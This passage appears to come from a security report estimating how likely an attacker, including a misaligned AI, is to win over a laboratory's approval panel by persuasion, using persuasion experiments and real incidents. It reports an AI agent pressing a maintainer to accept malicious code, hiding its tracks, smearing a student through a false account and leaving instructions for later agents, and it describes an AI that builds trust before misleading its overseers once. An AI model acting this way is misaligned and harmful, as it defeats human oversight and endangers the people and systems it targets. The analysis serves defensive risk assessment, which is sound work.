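| 9 | 0.09% | 1.25% | 5.7% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 1.17% | 7.8% |
| 13 | 0.01% | 1.20% | 11% |

If $p$, each approver's chance of giving in, stays constant as the panel grows, a larger panel is always safer. If $p$ rises by one percentage point per added approver, the best size is eleven, though a panel of eleven is only slightly safer than one of seven. If $p$ rises by two points, the best size is five. At that size $p$ is 18%, and adding two more approvers makes the panel slightly less safe and takes up more people's time.

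Enlarging a panel can make it safer even if each member becomes somewhat less careful. Suppose each member of a 3-of-5 panel has a 10% chance of giving in, and the laboratory adds two people and requires four approvals. The new 4-of-7 panel is safer as long as each member's chance of giving in, $p$, stays below about 13.6%, which is about a third higher than before.

A laboratory could estimate how $p$ changes with panel size by sending the same fake requests to panels of five and seven and recording each person's first vote, before any discussion. Telling a $p$ of 10% from one of 13.6% with reasonable confidence takes more than a thousand individual votes at each panel size. That would require many fake requests, and approvers who see so many will start to expect them.

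## How often and how fast can approvers be won over in practice?

Few laboratories will run tests on that scale, so for now any estimate of the persuasion rate, $p$, has to come from studies of other people making smaller decisions. The largest recent experiments measured how much a short conversation changes people's opinions.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a statement about UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. The human persuaders included random members of the public, the best performers in a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers, and 56 debaters who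 had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the AI systems moved people about 13 points towards the persuader's side, and the debaters moved them about 8. After the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and studied what it would have said in their place, they moved people just under 10 points. The AI's lead over human persuaders was a little smaller among people who already knew the issue well (5.4 points instead of 7.0), so expertise may protect approvers slightly.

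The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It sent about 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. A laboratory could limit messages to its approvers in the same way, but this would remove less than a third of the AI's effect. Checking facts might help more, because participants seemed largely unable to tell the persuaders' accurate claims from their inaccurate ones, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones.

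### Why an average shift is not a persuasion rate

Here, $p$ is the share of people who end up approving. Many different shares are compatible with an average shift of 13 points, so that shift does not imply $p = 0.13$.

Suppose everyone in a pool starts at 20 out of 100 in favour of a request and approves it only above 50. If a conversation raises each of them by 13 points, they all end at 33 and nobody approves. If it instead raises one person in six to 100 and leaves the rest at 20, the average shift is still about 13 points, but $p$ is now one in six. An attacker that knows who is on a 3-of-5 panel then succeeds 3.5% of the time instead of never.

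Real people may be closer to the second case. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had participants rate their opinion after every message from an AI persuader. The researchers sorted 84 of them into two groups by how their ratings changed. The 44 people in one group moved by about 4 points on average, and the 40 in the other moved by about 44 points.

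The average shift across both groups is about 23 points, which would leave everyone in the example short of 50. A shift of 44 points would take almost half of them to 64, and the attacker's chance against a known panel would be 46%. The user of the sorting method chooses how many groups it produces, so the real split may be less sharp. People in the second group moved early and then drifted partway back during the same conversation, so when the attacker asks for a vote could matter too.

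Most participants in these studies discussed public issues that they had no power to decide. In one part of Moore and colleagues' experiment, participants were closer to an approver's position because they chose a real decision from their own lives to discuss, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one. The AI changed their opinions too, but the researchers measured only what participants said, not what they then did.

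The share of people who change sides is a better guide to $p$ than the average shift in opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that, among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human.

Even so, 48% is probably far too high for an approver. A survey respondent who starts at 45 out of 100 has to shift only slightly to count as a convert, and supporting a policy in a survey doesn't commit them to anything. An approver who releases a dangerous file may lose their job, and they can phone the requester or ask a colleague before deciding.

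### From opinions to actions

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, with their names and email addresses. A conversation of about seven minutes with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The conversation therefore led a net 13 to 20 people in every 100 to sign, so 0.13 and 0.2 are reasonable values of $p$ for an act as small as signing a petition.

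The petition experiments also suggest that opinions may not be a reliable guide to behaviour. The first tested 15 combinations of AI model and type of conversation, and those that changed opinions most were no better at producing signatures. The second compared eight persuasion strategies. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best for changing opinions and the worst for getting people to sign.

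Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. An attacker might therefore do better by making a request that approvers are already inclined to grant, such as sharing a file with a trusted partner, than by trying to convert a hostile approver. For the same reason, a laboratory can't learn how its approvers would vote by surveying their opinions after a training exercise.

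The study with the debaters tested the fundraisers with real money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. But the share of people who gave anything at all was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the fundraisers. Most of the difference came from donors giving more, which has no equivalent when an approver can only approve or refuse a request.

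All these participants were paid to take part, whereas an approver can ignore a message. In the petition study, Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that getting people to engage at all may be the main obstacle to persuading them to act. If only one approver in four answers a stranger, a 20% success rate among those who answer gives a $p$ of 5%. An AI system that already works alongside the approvers wouldn't have this problem.

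In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied an assistant that people consult several times, as an approver might when using an AI to summarise requests. Participants answered two-choice science and reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with an AI. The AI always argued for the correct answer with some participants and always for the wrong one with others.

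When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned which assistant to trust. They followed the reliable one 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right.

Approvers rarely get such feedback, because the harm from a bad release may take months to appear and people may never trace it to the vote. A laboratory could provide some by mixing in test requests and revealing the right answers afterwards. The quiz figures probably overstate the danger. Nothing depended on the answers, and in the first two experiments the researchers measured trust using the last question, which was the one the participant had been least sure about. An approver with a clear reason to refuse should be harder to persuade.

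Feedback also teaches people to trust an assistant that has been right so far. A misaligned AI could exploit that trust by giving good advice for months and misleading the approvers only once.

Replacing some human approvers with AIs wouldn't remove the problem. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Inter-Agent Influence* that every AI model they tested could get AI overseers to approve requests that the overseers would otherwise have tended to reject.

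### Approving without being persuaded

Approvers let some bad requests through even when nobody has argued for them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass.

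Participants who decided on every action themselves approved 40% of these seven overreaching actions. A second group decided only on actions that an automatic reviewer passed to them, which included all seven, and approved 46% of the seven. A third group first wrote standing rules for what the assistant could do freely, what it must ask about and what it must never do. They approved 67% of the overreaching actions that reached them.

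Writing rules did not seem to make people stricter. Of their 140 rules, 114 told the assistant to ask, which put off the decision until the request arrived, and most people then said yes. If approval panels behave the same way, a rule that sends every unusual request to the panel protects a laboratory only if the panel is willing to refuse.

These rates overstate the error in one respect. The overreaching action approved most often was a phone call to confirm a flight, which few people would mind. Without it, the first group's approval rate falls from 40% to 32%. Some participants may also have been happy to get a lounge pass they hadn't asked for.

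If each member of a 3-of-5 panel independently approved bad requests 32% of the time, about 20% of those requests would pass even without an attacker. An attacker who had captured two members would get the third vote 69% of the time. In the earlier example, where honest approvers made mistakes 5% of the time, that figure was 14%.

A request to release model weights should get much more attention than a request for a lounge pass. The people in the first group spent about eight seconds on each decision, in a simulation where mistakes had no consequences for them. But approvers who handle many routine requests could develop similar habits, and an attacker can make a dangerous request look routine.

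### How long does it take to win someone over?

The evidence puts the grooming time, $g$, anywhere from minutes to more than a year, depending mostly on what the attacker wants. The conversations about policy took 14 minutes. Gressel and colleagues' experiment, in which 46% of participants installed an app for an AI partner, lasted a week. The participants believed that both of their partners were people and, according to Accounting Today's *Study finds bots 2.5x more effective scammers than humans*, were told to chat with each for at least 15 minutes a day.

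With only 22 participants, the true rate could be from about a quarter to two thirds. Professional scammers, who want people's savings rather than a small favour, take weeks or months to win someone over.

The best-known campaign to win over a software approver took much longer. XZ Utils is a free compression tool found on most Linux systems, and for years one volunteer decided which changes went into it. In October 2021, an account called Jia Tan began sending him useful fixes. During 2022, other accounts, probably false identities, complained about slow progress and pressed him to share the work. By March 2023, about 17 months after the first fix, Jia Tan was publishing official releases. In February 2024, the account added a back door that could have given the attacker access to a huge number of servers. A Microsoft engineer found it five weeks later, after noticing that his logins were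 taking half a second longer than usual.

The attacker had become an approver, so it didn't have to talk the volunteer into accepting a bad change. The laboratory equivalent would be getting an accomplice into the pool. One nearly successful case also can't show what is typical, because campaigns that failed early, or that nobody has discovered, leave no timeline to study.

The risk to a standing panel whose names are public depends heavily on whether grooming takes one month or 17 months on average. If the term is three months with no advance notice and everyone gives in eventually, an attacker who needs one month is almost certain to control the panel by the end of the term. At 17 months, the risk is 3.3% when people give in at a constant rate and about 0.0002% when grooming has four equal stages.

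Some people will never give in. If only 30% ever would, the attacker's chance can't exceed 16.3%, however long the term. There is also little evidence about which pattern of grooming times is realistic. Romance scams clearly have stages, which suggests that few victims give in very early. The laboratory experiments set deadlines, so they couldn't show how long people would have taken without them.

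### How long does persuasion last?

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants from their study of expert persuaders. Of those who had discussed policy, 2,782 rated the same statements again, in most cases about ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months.

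If the AI's effect fades at a steady proportional rate, these figures give a rough value for the duration of capture:

$$L = \frac{10}{\ln(12.9/1.9)} \approx 5.2 \text{ months}.$$

An attacker who captures one person a month would then hold about five people at a time, which gives a 0.28% risk per panel. Given the statistical uncertainty in the final 1.9 points, $L$ could be from about three to seven months, and the risk from 0.03% to 0.9%.

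This calculation again treats an average shift as a count of people. The remaining 1.9 points could mean that almost everybody kept a small part of the effect, or that about one in seven of those persuaded stayed fully persuaded. In the second case, some approvers would stay captured for much longer than five months. Because the researchers measured opinions only immediately after the conversation and months later, the effect might also have faded within weeks.

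A bigger problem is that participants had a single short conversation about each issue, with no follow-up. A determined attacker would keep in touch, as scammers do by messaging their victims daily, and an approver who has accepted a bribe can't easily back out. So five months is probably a low estimate for an attacker who works to keep the approvers it has won over. It may be reasonable for one who persuades an approver by argument and then ends contact.

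The attacker also doesn't need persuasion to last if it knows who is on the panel and can talk to them just before the vote. Fast decay of persuasion helps the laboratory mainly against an attacker that has to gradually win over people in the pool and wait for a favourable draw.

### Who raises the alarm?

The report probability, $d$, has the least evidence behind it. Software seems unlikely to be able to supply the reports. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-scam conversations through three widely used content filters, which flagged none of them, probably because each message looks like ordinary friendliness. Commercial AI systems also denied being AI when asked, so an approver can't expose an attacker just by asking whether it is human.

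A laboratory depends on people to notice and speak up, as they did when an AI agent pressed a software maintainer to approve malicious code. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the testers had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. AISI catalogued 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

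The agent that targeted the maintainer first researched the people who ran the project. When someone publicly challenged its code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. According to Red Sky Alliance, it kept trying for 34 hours. The attempt resembles the XZ Utils campaign in its use of useful code and invented supporters, but it took less than two days instead of years. The agent may have failed partly because it rushed, a mistake that a more patient one might avoid.

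SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that a student at the University of Texas at Dallas warned the maintainer that the code contained malware. The agent responded by using a separate false account to discredit the student.

The formula for $d$ includes only reports from the people the attacker approaches, but this warning came from an onlooker. Open-source projects discuss changes in public, where anyone can spot a problem, but an approver's conversations are usually private. Suppose a target reports an approach 10% of the time, and five colleagues can also read the conversation, each with an independent 5% chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report rises to about 30%. However, those colleagues may work out who is on the panel.

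One refusal provides almost no information about $p$. Even if 90% of maintainers would have approved the code, a maintainer picked at random would refuse one time in ten. The incident also cannot show how often agents try such things. AISI says it cannot tell how likely the behaviour is outside these tests, and that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several of the cases because it depended on human vigilance.

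AISI itself found out when its security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. By then, one agent had left public instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. A laboratory that acts on a report should therefore block the reported identity and also look for what the attacker has left behind.

### The base case across the uncertainty

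The next table applies a range of persuasion rates to the pool of 60, with a panel of five and three approvals needed. The middle columns assume that the panel is secret and the attacker approaches 20 people. The second of these also assumes that each approach has a 10% chance of being reported, and that one report before the vote stops the attack. The last column applies to an attacker who either approaches the whole pool without being reported or knows the five names and approaches only them.

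| $p$ | Closest measurement | 20 hidden approaches | Same, with $d = 0.1$ | Whole pool approached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% success, if one person in four replies | 0.004% | 0.0007% | 0.12% |
| 13% | Extra petition signatures, first experiment | 0.07% | 0.01% | 1.8% |
| 20% | Extra petition signatures, second experiment | 0.24% | 0.04% | 5.8% |
| 30% | Opponents of a policy converted by humans (24–34%) | 0.78% | 0.13% | 16.3% |
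| 46% | App installed at an AI's request | 2.6% | 0.42% | 42.5% |
| 60% | Quiz advice from a reliable AI (67%) | 5.4% | 0.87% | 68.3% |

For a panel drawn by lottery, the chance of capture depends most on the persuasion rate, $p$. With 20 hidden approaches, raising $p$ from 5% to 60% makes capture about 1,300 times as likely. The attacker has to persuade three different people, so when $p$ is low, doubling it makes capture almost eight times as likely.

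The other unknowns matter less over the ranges considered here. Approaching all 60 people instead of 20 multiplies the risk by 13 to 28. Varying $L$ across its plausible values changes the risk by a factor of about 30 for an attacker who captures one person a month, and a 10% report probability divides it by about six.

The report probability $d$ would have to be much higher, about one third, to change the result as much as the whole range of $p$ does. With $p = 0.3$ and 20 hidden approaches, a $d$ of 30% cuts the risk from 0.78% to about 0.002%. A $d$ of one third might be achievable among staff who expect to be targeted and trust their reporting line, but no measurement shows whether it is.

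For a standing panel whose names are public, grooming time can matter more than either. If grooming takes 17 months and terms last three months, even an attacker who could eventually persuade every member will usually run out of time.

Trained approvers deciding on a dangerous request probably belong in the top half of the table, since the higher rates all come from people who had little to lose by saying yes. But the experiments gave the persuaders little time or information about their targets. An attacker who spends months studying 60 people could do better than an AI that has a stranger's attention for 14 minutes.

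A laboratory could narrow the range by trying a realistic but harmless persuasion attempt on its own staff, although a pool of 60 is too small to give a precise estimate. If it tested everyone once and three people gave in, the best estimate of $p$ would be 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 14%. If an attacker can approach the whole pool, that range implies a risk of capture between about 0.001% and 2.2%.
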